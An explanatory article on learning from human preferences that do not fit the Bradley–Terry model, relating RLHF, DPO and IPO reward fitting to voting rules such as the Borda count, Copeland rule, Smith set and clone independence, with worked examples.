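# Learning from human preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the voting-theory properties of the methods

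## Pairwise preferences, reward models and voting rules

Learning from human preferences is a stage in training language models. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of documents, and developers then usually fine-tune it on sample answers from experts. In the preference stage, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of response they chose. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons to assign each response a numerical score, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. RLHF and its close relatives assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that relates two responses' scores to the probability that a person chooses one over the other. The choices of a large group may not fit this formula, and developers then have to decide how much weight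 to give each person's preferences, which is an old question in voting theory.

### From comparisons to a score

An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to just claim to have been busy. Annotators could instead score each response out of ten, but comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable than absolute scores, according to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026).

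For a given prompt, the preference function P(y ≻ y') is the share of people who prefer response y to response y'. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) equivalently describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1, so if the first is 0.6, the second is 0.4.

If annotators choose y over y' in 60% of comparisons, each of them might hesitate and pick y six times out of ten, or 60% of them might firmly prefer y while 40% firmly prefer y'. Standard practice assumes the first case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that this practice treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common judgement.

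The Bradley–Terry model puts that reading into a formula. It gives each response one score r(y) and sets

P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))] = σ(r(y) − r(y')),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Only differences between scores matter. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. One can derive the formula by supposing that a person perceives each response's score plus an independent random error, and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the logistic function comes out exactly.

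Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. For each comparison in which an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the reward model incurs the log loss

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 above the loser and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. With only one pair, minimizing the loss recovers the true share. When 60% of people prefer y, the loss is lowest when y leads by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which the formula converts back to 0.6.

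The next step trains the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x, the language model is a policy. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the new policy, of log(π/π_ref); it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The best policy has a closed form:

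π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

A smaller β makes the trained policy favour the more popular response more strongly. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and 60% of people prefer one of them, which corresponds to a score lead of 0.41. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the preferred response 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, and as β shrinks further the other response almost disappears. Lowering β also magnifies small errors in the scores, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

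*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the closed form gives the difference between two responses' scores as β times the difference between their values of log(π/π_ref). Substituting this into the log loss leaves the policy as the only unknown, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. DPO still assumes the Bradley–Terry model and therefore shares its problems.

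### Two ways of not fitting

The Bradley–Terry model is unlikely to fit every pairwise share exactly, because it has too few free parameters. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own share, but ten scores supply only nine independent differences. The model therefore constrains the shares strongly, in particular by requiring the odds to multiply. If P(a ≻ b) = 0.6, the odds for a over b are 3 to 2; if P(b ≻ c) = 0.6 as well, the odds for a over c must be 9 to 4, so P(a ≻ c) must equal 9/13, about 0.69. If 90% of people in fact prefer a to c, no set of scores reproduces all three shares. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the scores with the lowest log loss imply shares of 0.68 for a over b, 0.68 for b over c and 0.82 for a over c. These are all wrong, although the order a, b, c is right.

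Replacing the logistic function with a steeper curve fixes this for these three numbers, but not in general. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars that no such curve can fit. The cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their comfort falls in the same order. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the gap is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some randomness. The shares can then be 6/8 for car 1 over car 2, 5/8 for car 3 over car 4, 7/8 for car 1 over car 3, and 1 for car 2 over car 4.

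With a single score per car, the first two shares require r(1) − r(2) > r(3) − r(4). Rearranged, that is r(1) − r(3) > r(2) − r(4), so buyers should prefer car 1 to car 3 at least as strongly as they prefer car 2 to car 4, but they do not. These preferences still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that a higher-ranked car does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every third car. Shah and colleagues also prove that, for any number of items from four upward, some preferences satisfying this condition stay a fixed average distance away from every single-score model, so the misfit need not shrink as items are added.

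Cycles are a more serious failure. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, ask three people to rank three colours:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | red | green | blue |
| 2nd | blue | red | green |
| 3rd | green | blue | red |

Each person's preferences are consistent, but the group's two-to-one majorities form a cycle. Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it. No score can match all three majorities, because it would have to put red above blue, blue above green and green above red. Given equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry model assigns all three colours the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

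It helps to keep two words apart here. Preferences are ill-fitting when the shares depart from the Bradley–Terry formula, and cyclic when majorities run in a circle. Cyclic preferences are always ill-fitting, but the cars show that the reverse is false. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, locate the boundary exactly. If no pair is tied, some score ranks every pair as the majority does if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle one can line the responses up and number them; with a cycle no numbering works. Checking triples is enough, because a longer cycle always contains a cycle of three. (If a beats b and b beats c, then either c beats a, which closes a triangle, or a beats c, and one can drop b and repeat the argument on the shorter cycle.)

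A score that ranks the options in the majority's order exists if and only if the majority's preferences are not cyclic. Even when such a score exists, minimising the log loss may fail to find it if the preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

### Groups that fit separately and not together

Both failures can occur even when every individual obeys the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the population prefers a to b with probability 0.9 and is indifferent between b and c, while the other half is indifferent between a and b and prefers b to c with probability 0.9. Each half fits the model exactly and prefers a to c with probability 0.9. Averaging the halves gives P(a ≻ b) = P(b ≻ c) = 0.7 and P(a ≻ c) = 0.9. The pooled population does not fit the model, because the first two probabilities would imply P(a ≻ c) = 49/58, or about 0.84.

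Pooling can also create a cycle. If Ana, Bob and Carla each have Bradley–Terry scores spaced two points apart in the order of their rankings, each sometimes chooses against their own ranking. A random member of the trio then prefers red to blue with probability 0.59, and likewise blue to green and green to red. The cycle remains for any positive spacing, but weakens as the spacing shrinks.

Several theoretical papers start from this mixture, including *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which both assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own scores and study what happens to the average. A similar account may apply to language models' own choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) explain circular choices by language models as a blend of several consistent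 orderings. Using only one person's comparisons could restore the Bradley–Terry assumption, but Zeng and colleagues object that this wastes data. In the case of Ana, Bob and Carla, it would also settle the disagreement by ignoring two of the three people.

### Voting rules, winners and the Smith set

A voting rule takes everyone's preferences over a set of options and returns one winner. Suppose two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The plurality rule, which counts first places, returns blue. A probabilistic voting rule instead returns a probability for each option. For example, a rule that picks a person at random and adopts that person's favourite gives blue a probability of 3/5 and red 2/5.

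Blue is also the Condorcet winner in this group, meaning the option that a majority prefers to each other option. It beats both red and green by three to two. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, and a rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always selects that winner when there is one. The scores that minimise the log loss on these five people's comparisons put red first, so choosing the top-scoring option is not Condorcet-consistent. Red comes first because these scores rank options by Borda score, which is how often an option is preferred to a randomly drawn alternative.

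Ana, Bob and Carla have no Condorcet winner, since every colour loses to some other colour. However, a Condorcet winner can exist even when there is a cycle. Liu and colleagues construct an example with four responses, where the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them, with shares of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. No score can respect all the majorities, but the fourth response is still the obvious best. A cycle matters for choosing a single answer only if it is at the top.

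The Smith set extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to cases with such a cycle. It is the smallest non-empty set of options whose every member beats every option outside it by majority. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Smith set contains only that option. If brown is added to the three colours and Ana, Bob and Carla all rank it last, the Smith set is red, blue and green. Green cannot be left out, because it beats red. A rule is Smith-consistent if it gives probability only to members of the Smith set. In the example, such a rule must give brown zero probability but can divide the probability among the other three in any way.

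*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides all the responses into ranked groups, with the Smith set at the top. If no two responses tie, there is exactly one way to do this so that each group is either a single response or a cycle and every response beats all those in lower groups.

### Why a policy is a probabilistic voting rule

For a given prompt, the annotators are the voters and the possible responses, up to some maximum length, are the options. Training takes the annotators' preferences and produces a policy, which assigns a probability to each response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that this mapping from preferences to policy is a probabilistic voting rule, so one can ask whether any given training method is Condorcet-consistent.

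The analogy with voting has limits. Most training methods use only the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, so they cannot implement rules such as plurality, which require people's first choices. Halpern and colleagues add that annotators compare only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the system must guess the results of the other comparisons. The KL penalty also makes the outcome depend on the reference policy, which no annotator voted for.

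Researchers have proposed four approaches to preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can keep one score per response, and either accept the voting rule this implies or change how they fit the score. They can train a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y') without scoring either, and then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, as Munos and colleagues do; voting theorists call the ideal result a maximal lottery. They can aim for proportionality, so that a response that 30% of people support appears about 30% of the time. Or they can let one response depend on another, as in Stackelberg learning from human feedback. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes this method as one in which a leader responds first and a follower learns to produce a response that is preferred to the leader's.

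## Keeping one reward score

Developers can fit the Bradley–Terry model to preferences that do not obey it, as standard RLHF already does. The fitted scores mispredict some pairwise shares, but they still rank the responses, and the rest of RLHF works as usual. There is a serious case for keeping this approach.

Every preference-learning method implies some voting rule, as the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes. Giving up the single reward score therefore means adopting another rule, which has its own faults. The Bradley–Terry fit at least amounts to a familiar rule, the Borda count.

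A reward model can also score responses that no annotator has seen, because it takes the text of a response as input, whereas a classical voting rule ranks only the options on the ballot. A preference model can compare unseen responses too, but comparing 100 of them with each other takes up to 4,950 evaluations, and the resulting preferences may form cycles. A reward model needs 100 evaluations, and its scores always give a ranking.

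Finally, the Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses. Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, which is a reasonable aim for one assistant that serves many people. They also report the standard complaint that it favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

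The link between the Bradley–Terry fit and the Borda count is a theorem with a short proof. Fix a prompt and a finite set of responses. Suppose that developers know the true share P(i ≻ j) for every pair, weight all pairs equally, and may give each response any score they like. The log loss is then

L(r) = −Σ P(i ≻ j) · log σ(r_i − r_j),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. Differentiating with respect to one score gives

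∂L/∂r_i = Σ_{j≠i} [σ(r_i − r_j) − P(i ≻ j)].

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every i, so

Σ_{j≠i} σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_{j≠i} P(i ≻ j).

The right-hand side, B_i, is the Borda score of response i multiplied by the number of alternatives. The left-hand side is the fitted model's prediction of the same quantity. The model may therefore be wrong about every pair and still predict each response's average win rate exactly.

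It remains to show that a higher B_i means a higher r_i. Define f(t) = Σ_j σ(t − r_j), where the sum includes every response. At t = r_i, this sum equals the left-hand side above plus the j = i term, σ(0) = 1/2, so f(r_i) = B_i + 1/2. The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. Hence r_i > r_j exactly when B_i > B_j.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the minimum to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Lester Ford rediscovered it in 1957. Both assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the ranking result in nearly its present form. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought it to RLHF and applied it to any "hidden context", meaning information that affects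 people's choices but never reaches the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the more harmless response.

If developers draw some responses more often than others, the same proof gives Borda scores measured against that uneven mixture, so the ranking depends partly on which model wrote the candidates. If they compare some pairs more often than others in an arbitrary pattern, each response gets its own version of f and the proof no longer holds.

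The loss must also have a minimum. Ford showed that finite scores exist, and are unique up to a constant, if any response can be linked to any other by a chain in which each response has won at least one comparison against the next. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, found that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of preferences in OpenAI's CoVal dataset meet this condition. When a response never loses, the loss keeps falling however high its score rises. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on squared scores. The penalty adds an increasing term to f, so the ranking still follows the Borda count.

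The least realistic assumption is that each response's score can be chosen freely. A real reward model computes scores from numerical features of the text, so it cannot change one response's score without affecting others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward linear in fixed features cannot in general implement the Borda count and can even reverse a unanimous preference.

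In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split the avoidable log loss into two parts. One arises because the features merge responses that people can tell apart, and the other because no score fits the preferences that remain after this merging. Finer features reduce the merging but can expose more cycles in the preferences. In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Given unlimited data, extra features cannot worsen the best possible fit, since the reward model could ignore them, so the higher loss with many features probably reflects limited data or imperfect training.

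### Five voters and three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the five voters from the previous section to show what can go wrong. Two voters rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Each colour appears in ten comparisons, five against each rival.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won, out of 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Fitted reward | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 |
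| Majorities won, out of 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Red wins all five comparisons with green and two of the five with blue, for a total of seven. Blue wins three against each rival, for a total of six, and green wins two, both against blue. Red therefore has the highest Borda score and the highest reward, although three of the five voters put blue first. With a weak enough KL penalty, the trained policy would nearly always answer "red".

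The fitted rewards imply that 82% of people prefer red to green and 58% prefer red to blue. The true shares are 100% and 40%. Both pairs add up to 140%, as the theorem requires, but the model ranks red above blue when most people prefer blue. This happens because everyone prefers red to green while only 60% prefer blue to green, and a model with one score per colour can fit that difference only by scoring red above blue.

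Without green, blue beats red by three to two, and its reward is higher by log(3/2), or about 0.41. Removing green therefore changes which of red and blue wins, even though no voter has changed their mind about those two. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on how each voter ranks those two. The violation is less serious than it looks, because Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet this requirement together with a few other basic ones.

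Some economists would go further and defend red as the winner. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) describes a weaker requirement from Eric Maskin, which lets the ranking of two options also depend on how many others each voter places between them. The two voters who favour red put green between red and blue, so red leads by two places on each of their ballots. The three who favour blue put red immediately below it, so blue leads by one place on each of theirs. Red's total lead of four exceeds blue's three. In this view green is relevant because its position suggests that red's supporters care more. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies Maskin's requirement together with Arrow's other conditions, the usual conditions for majority rule and a mild consistency condition.

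The argument is weaker for language models than for elections. Election candidates are usually distinct people, but the responses in a comparison set are whatever a model happened to generate, which can include near-duplicates. Adding a second, nearly identical green would widen red's lead without adding any information about how much people like red.

The Borda count also cannot measure how much a choice matters to someone when there are only two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers mostly come from richer families. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training then removes information that poorer students badly need, even though leaving it out helps the majority only a little. This is a real fault, but majority voting gives the same result, so it is no reason to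 prefer that method to the Borda count. The Borda count may even do tolerably well on average welfare. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues call RLHF with limits on the reward "a decent utilitarian aligner" in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting. In the colour example, suppose two of blue's three supporters falsely rank green above red. Red's total falls to 5, green's rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. Almost every voting rule can be manipulated in some way, but here it is easy because an annotator only has to rank the strongest rival last.

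Voting theorists still disagree about whether the Borda count or majority rule is better. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* defends majority rule against the mathematician Donald Saari, the Borda count's most systematic recent advocate. In practice, a developer can use a single score without being committed to red.

### Changing the loss: identity preference optimization

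One might hope to fix the problem with a different loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) resembles DPO in training the policy directly on comparisons, but it replaces the log loss with a squared error. Write h(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], the amount by which training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability. With every pair weighted equally, IPO minimises

Σ [h(y) − h(y') − P(y ≻ y')/τ]²

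over ordered pairs, where a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Each pair appears in both orders. Taken alone, a pair would set the difference h(y) − h(y') to the margin divided by 2τ. The margins of different pairs usually conflict, and the least-squares compromise between them is

h(y) = B(y)/(τmn) + constant,

where m is the number of responses, n the number of voters and B(y) the number of comparisons that y wins.

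Holliday and colleagues derive this result and identify the policy as a version of proportional Borda. Standard proportional Borda gives each option a probability proportional to its Borda score, so red gets 47%, blue 40% and green 13%. IPO instead multiplies each option's reference probability by an exponential function of its Borda score. If the reference policy gives all three colours equally often and τ = 0.1, IPO gives 65% red, 33% blue and 2% green.

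IPO and DPO put the colours in the same order in this example, and neither makes blue the winner, but they space the scores differently. In IPO the difference h(y) − h(y') depends only on how many comparisons y and y' each won, while in DPO it also depends on how many the other responses won. Holliday and colleagues show that DPO fails two conditions that standard proportional Borda satisfies, positive and negative involvement. Roughly, positive involvement means that an additional voter who ranks a response first should not make it less likely, and negative involvement means that one who ranks it last should not make it more likely. IPO always keeps h(y) − h(y') below 1/τ, so when a response never loses, its fit remains finite without the extra penalty that DPO needs.

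### Changing the labels: majority votes and the Copeland rule

Changing the labels can change the ranking. Suppose several people judge each pair and developers keep only the majority's verdict. In the proof above, each share P(i ≻ j) becomes 1 if a majority prefers i to j and 0 otherwise, so B_i becomes the number of rivals that i beats by majority. Ranking options by this number is the Copeland rule. Blue beats both rivals, red beats only green, and green beats neither, so blue comes first.

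In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that fitting a reward to majority labels implements the Copeland rule. They conclude that the fit is Condorcet-consistent. It also puts first any response that more than half of the voters rank first, reproduces the whole majority order when there is no cycle, and respects unanimous preferences. If no pair is tied, the top-scoring response also belongs to the Smith set. Each member of that set beats every outsider, and outsiders can beat only each other, so every member has more wins than any outsider.

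Their proof has a repairable gap. It sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which assumes that the loss has a minimum. Condorcet consistency concerns cases with a Condorcet winner. Such a winner never loses under majority labels, so the unpenalised log loss has no minimum and the winner's score grows without limit. The penalty on squared scores solves this. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squares, and each of the three pairs counted once, the scores are about 1.76 for blue, 0 for red and −1.76 for green.

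Those equal gaps also show that majority labels discard the size of each majority. Everyone prefers red to green and only three of five prefer blue to red, but the fit treats the two results alike. This loss may be acceptable if the aim is to find the majority's choice, but the fit is a poor basis for deciding how often the policy should give each answer.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent training pipelines already replace conflicting labels with the majority label, mainly to remove noise. Cost is a bigger obstacle for other pipelines, since a majority vote requires several labels for every pair.

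### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF may get this benefit without modification, because developers usually collect only one label per pair. They assume that exactly one annotator compares any two distinct responses to a prompt. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. They prove that, under this assumption, ordinary reward fitting is Condorcet-consistent and reproduces the majority order whenever there is one. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice.

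The theorem is correct, given the same penalty, but its "majority" is a majority of the labels collected. If each pair has only one label, every share is 0 or 1 and each majority is one person. A Condorcet winner is then a response that happened to win all of its comparisons, and most of the wider population may not prefer it.

If we choose one of the five voters independently at random to label each pair in the colour example, red always beats green, and blue beats each of the other colours with probability 0.6.

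| Blue against red | Blue against green | Probability | Highest fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue wins | Blue wins | 0.36 | Blue |
| Blue wins | Green wins | 0.24 | Three-way tie |
| Red wins | Blue wins | 0.24 | Red |
| Red wins | Green wins | 0.16 | Red |

Blue, the population's Condorcet winner, ranks first only 36% of the time, while red ranks first 40% of the time. If one randomly chosen voter labels all three pairs, blue ranks first 60% of the time and red 40%, but the fit then just reproduces that voter's ranking. This second case resembles the OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues cite, in which each annotator ranked four to nine responses.

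The guarantee also depends on the reward model treating each prompt separately. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand paraphrases of the colour question, each with one label per pair, and the reward model treats them all as the same question. The dataset will have about 600 labels for blue over red and 400 for red over blue. The log loss counts every label instead of only the majority label for each pair, so the fitted rewards return to about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Single labels therefore lead to the Copeland rule only if the reward model does not generalise between prompts, and generalising is one of the main reasons for having a reward model. Xiao and colleagues call the benefit "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets, and recommend explicit majority labels where developers can afford several annotators per pair.

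## Making reward models ignore duplicates and respect unanimity

Majority labels change the voting rule behind a reward model, but they leave two problems that are more basic. Adding paraphrases of a response to the comparison set can change which response gets the highest reward. A reward model that computes its scores from features of the text can also score y below y' even when every annotator prefers y. Researchers have proposed repairs for both that keep one score per response.

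### How paraphrases change a ranking

When a language model answers the same question many times, it tends to produce a few answers in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of each answer depends as much on how developers sample and filter responses as on what people like. The Borda count is sensitive to that number because it treats each version as a separate alternative.

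*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* gives an example with three descriptions of Paris, one each about romance, art and food. 40% of people rank them romance, art, food; 30% rank them food, romance, art; and 30% rank them art, food, romance. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry model and, given two descriptions adjacent in their own ranking, picks the higher one 91% of the time. Overall, people choose romance over art 64% of the time, art over food 64% of the time, and food over romance 55% of the time.

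| Sum of shares won | Romance | Art | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description of each kind | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| After adding a copy of food | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 |

The fitted reward follows the Borda count, which here sums a description's win rates against every description, counting its comparison with itself as 0.5. Romance has the highest reward at first. Adding a second food description puts art ahead, because art does well against food and romance does badly. Using majority labels does not remove the duplicate's effect, because the three descriptions start tied with one majority win each and the copy of food gives art a second.

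This can happen without a cycle. Among the five voters who ranked red, blue and green, adding three copies of blue is enough to move blue above red. Someone who controls the comparison set can therefore influence the result without changing any labels.

Voting theorists have studied this problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman proposed independence of clones, the requirement that copies of a candidate should not change who wins. Developers can handle exact copies by merging their data. Near-copies are harder because annotators may treat them slightly differently, and there is no obvious point at which two texts become the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* defines a reward-fitting method as robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one changes no existing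 reward by more than δ and gives the two neighbours rewards that differ by at most δ. The definition assumes that the data reproduce the population's true preference shares, because extra comparisons of a near-copy would otherwise carry useful information.

### Giving crowded regions less weight

The repair in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* keeps the log loss and weights each comparison:

−Σ w(y) · w(y') · P(y ≻ y') · log σ(r(y) − r(y')) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)².

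The weights come from an embedding, which represents each text as a point in space so that similar texts lie close together. The weight w(y) is the fraction of that space nearer to y than to any other response in the set, so a response with many close neighbours gets a smaller weight than an isolated one. If the responses are evenly spread, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to the usual one.

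The proof of the Borda theorem carries over with these weights. The fit now ranks responses by Σ w(y') · P(y ≻ y'), the chance of beating a rival drawn according to the weights instead of uniformly. In the Paris example, suppose each topic has a weight of one third and the two food descriptions split food's third. The weighted win rates are 0.53 for romance, 0.50 for art and 0.47 for food, with or without the copy.

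Near-copies split the original response's weight only approximately. Three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, so the new response and its neighbour at (1,1) together hold 0.42. As the new response moves closer to (1,1), their combined weight approaches 0.375. The proof also assumes that no annotator's score changes by more than a constant K times the distance between two responses, so close neighbours win nearly the same shares. The weighted loss then hardly changes when a near-copy is added, and the penalty on squared scores keeps the loss's minimum from moving far.

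The guarantee depends on how well the distance measure reflects annotators' judgments. Two medical answers that differ by the word "not" may be close together in an embedding even though annotators judge them very differently. K must then be very large, and the guarantee covers only responses that are even closer together. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method changes the developer's task from detecting duplicates to deciding which responses count as close. The developer must also choose the space over which to measure the weights. If much of that space corresponds to no sensible text, a strange, isolated response can get more weight than a typical one.

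The paper's experiment used the question "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and imitated three types of annotator, with the same pattern of preferences as above. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons contained descriptions focused on food, art and romance, and another also contained descriptions focused on restaurants. Ordinary training gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art on the second. With the weighted loss, the averages were roughly the same on both. This confirms that the mechanism can operate in a neural reward model. However, the experiment does not show how often duplicates distort real reward models, because it used one prompt, simulated annotators and responses written to fall into separate topics.

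The weighted fit is still a Borda count, so it keeps that rule's other properties and can pass over a Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries ignore exact duplicates without weights, but Halpern and colleagues note that even very near duplicates can change them.

### When a linear reward reverses a unanimous preference

If each response can have any score, reward fitting respects unanimity, meaning that it scores y above y' when everyone prefers y to y'. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality. Reward fitting meets it because anyone who prefers y' to a third response also prefers y to that response, so y has the higher Borda score. A reward model that computes scores from shared features can violate the requirement.

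*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the simplest such reward model in a setting it calls linear social choice. Each response y has a fixed list of d numerical features, x_y, and its reward is the weighted sum θ · x_y. Developers choose only the weights θ, as when they freeze a language model and train a new final layer. Each annotator also ranks responses by some weighted sum of the same features.

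The restriction rules out many rankings. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses whose single feature equals 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order of that feature, but not in any of the other four orders.

Training minimises the sum of n(y ≻ y') · ℓ(r(y') − r(y)), where n(y ≻ y') is the number of annotators who prefer y to y' and ℓ is a loss function. The usual log loss is ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(t)). *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that if ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing, then for some features and annotators the best linear reward reverses a unanimous preference. The log, exponential and hinge losses all meet these conditions, so none of them guarantees that the reward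 respects unanimity.

The original proof uses six responses. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that four are enough. Suppose the responses have two features:

| | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 0.86 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.54 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c' | (−0.02, 0.01) | −0.004 |

Two thirds of annotators weight the features by (1, 3) and rank the responses a, b, c', c. The other third weight them by (−1, 0) and rank the responses c', c, b, a. Everyone prefers c' to c, and the two groups disagree about every other pair. The log loss is lowest at θ ≈ (0.32, 0.22), which ranks c above c'.

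We can picture θ as an arrow, and each comparison as an arrow from the less preferred response to the more preferred one. The reward ranks a pair correctly if the angle between θ and that pair's arrow is less than 90 degrees. The arrow from c to c' is between 45 and 100 times shorter than the others, so that comparison adds almost the same amount to the loss whichever way θ ranks it. Training therefore turns θ to fit the longer arrows, and the reward ranks c and c' in the wrong order.

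If all annotators shared the majority's ranking, training could keep lengthening θ in the direction (1, 3) until every comparison, however short, had almost no loss. Disagreement prevents this, because a large score gap produces a high loss for each annotator who prefers the lower-scored option. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the effect to a limited budget that goes to the longest and most frequent comparisons. They show that an explicit limit on the length of θ can cause the same failure with a single annotator.

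Nasipuri and colleagues note a small error in the published six-response proof. The proof's weights for the majority do not produce the majority's stated ranking, but other weights do, so the theorem still holds.

In the four-response example, the scores of c and c' are in the wrong order but differ by only 0.004, so a trained policy would treat the two responses almost alike. The reversal is more worrying when two responses are close in feature space but differ in a way that people care about.

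### Ranking under the linear constraint

In the same example, training violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires a method to return the ranking that matches the majority's preference on every pair whenever a linear reward can produce that ranking. Here a linear reward can produce the majority ranking a, b, c', c, but training does not return it.

Fitting a linear reward to majority labels fixes this second violation but does not guarantee that the reward respects unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that no method can guarantee this if it uses only the direction of each majority and must return a linear reward. In the proof, the majorities form a ranking that no linear reward can reproduce, so any output must reverse at least one of them. A majority's direction is the same whether it is narrow or unanimous, so for every possible output, some population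 with these majorities is unanimous on a pair that the output reverses. The linear constraint causes this failure, since fitting majority labels does respect unanimity when each alternative's score can be set independently.

The paper's repair is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It uses unanimity as well as majorities, and works as follows:

1. Keep only those weights θ that rank every unanimous pair correctly.
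2. Count each response's majority wins. Among the responses that some remaining θ can rank first, put the one with the most wins first.
3. Fix that choice and fill the second place in the same way, then the third, and so on.

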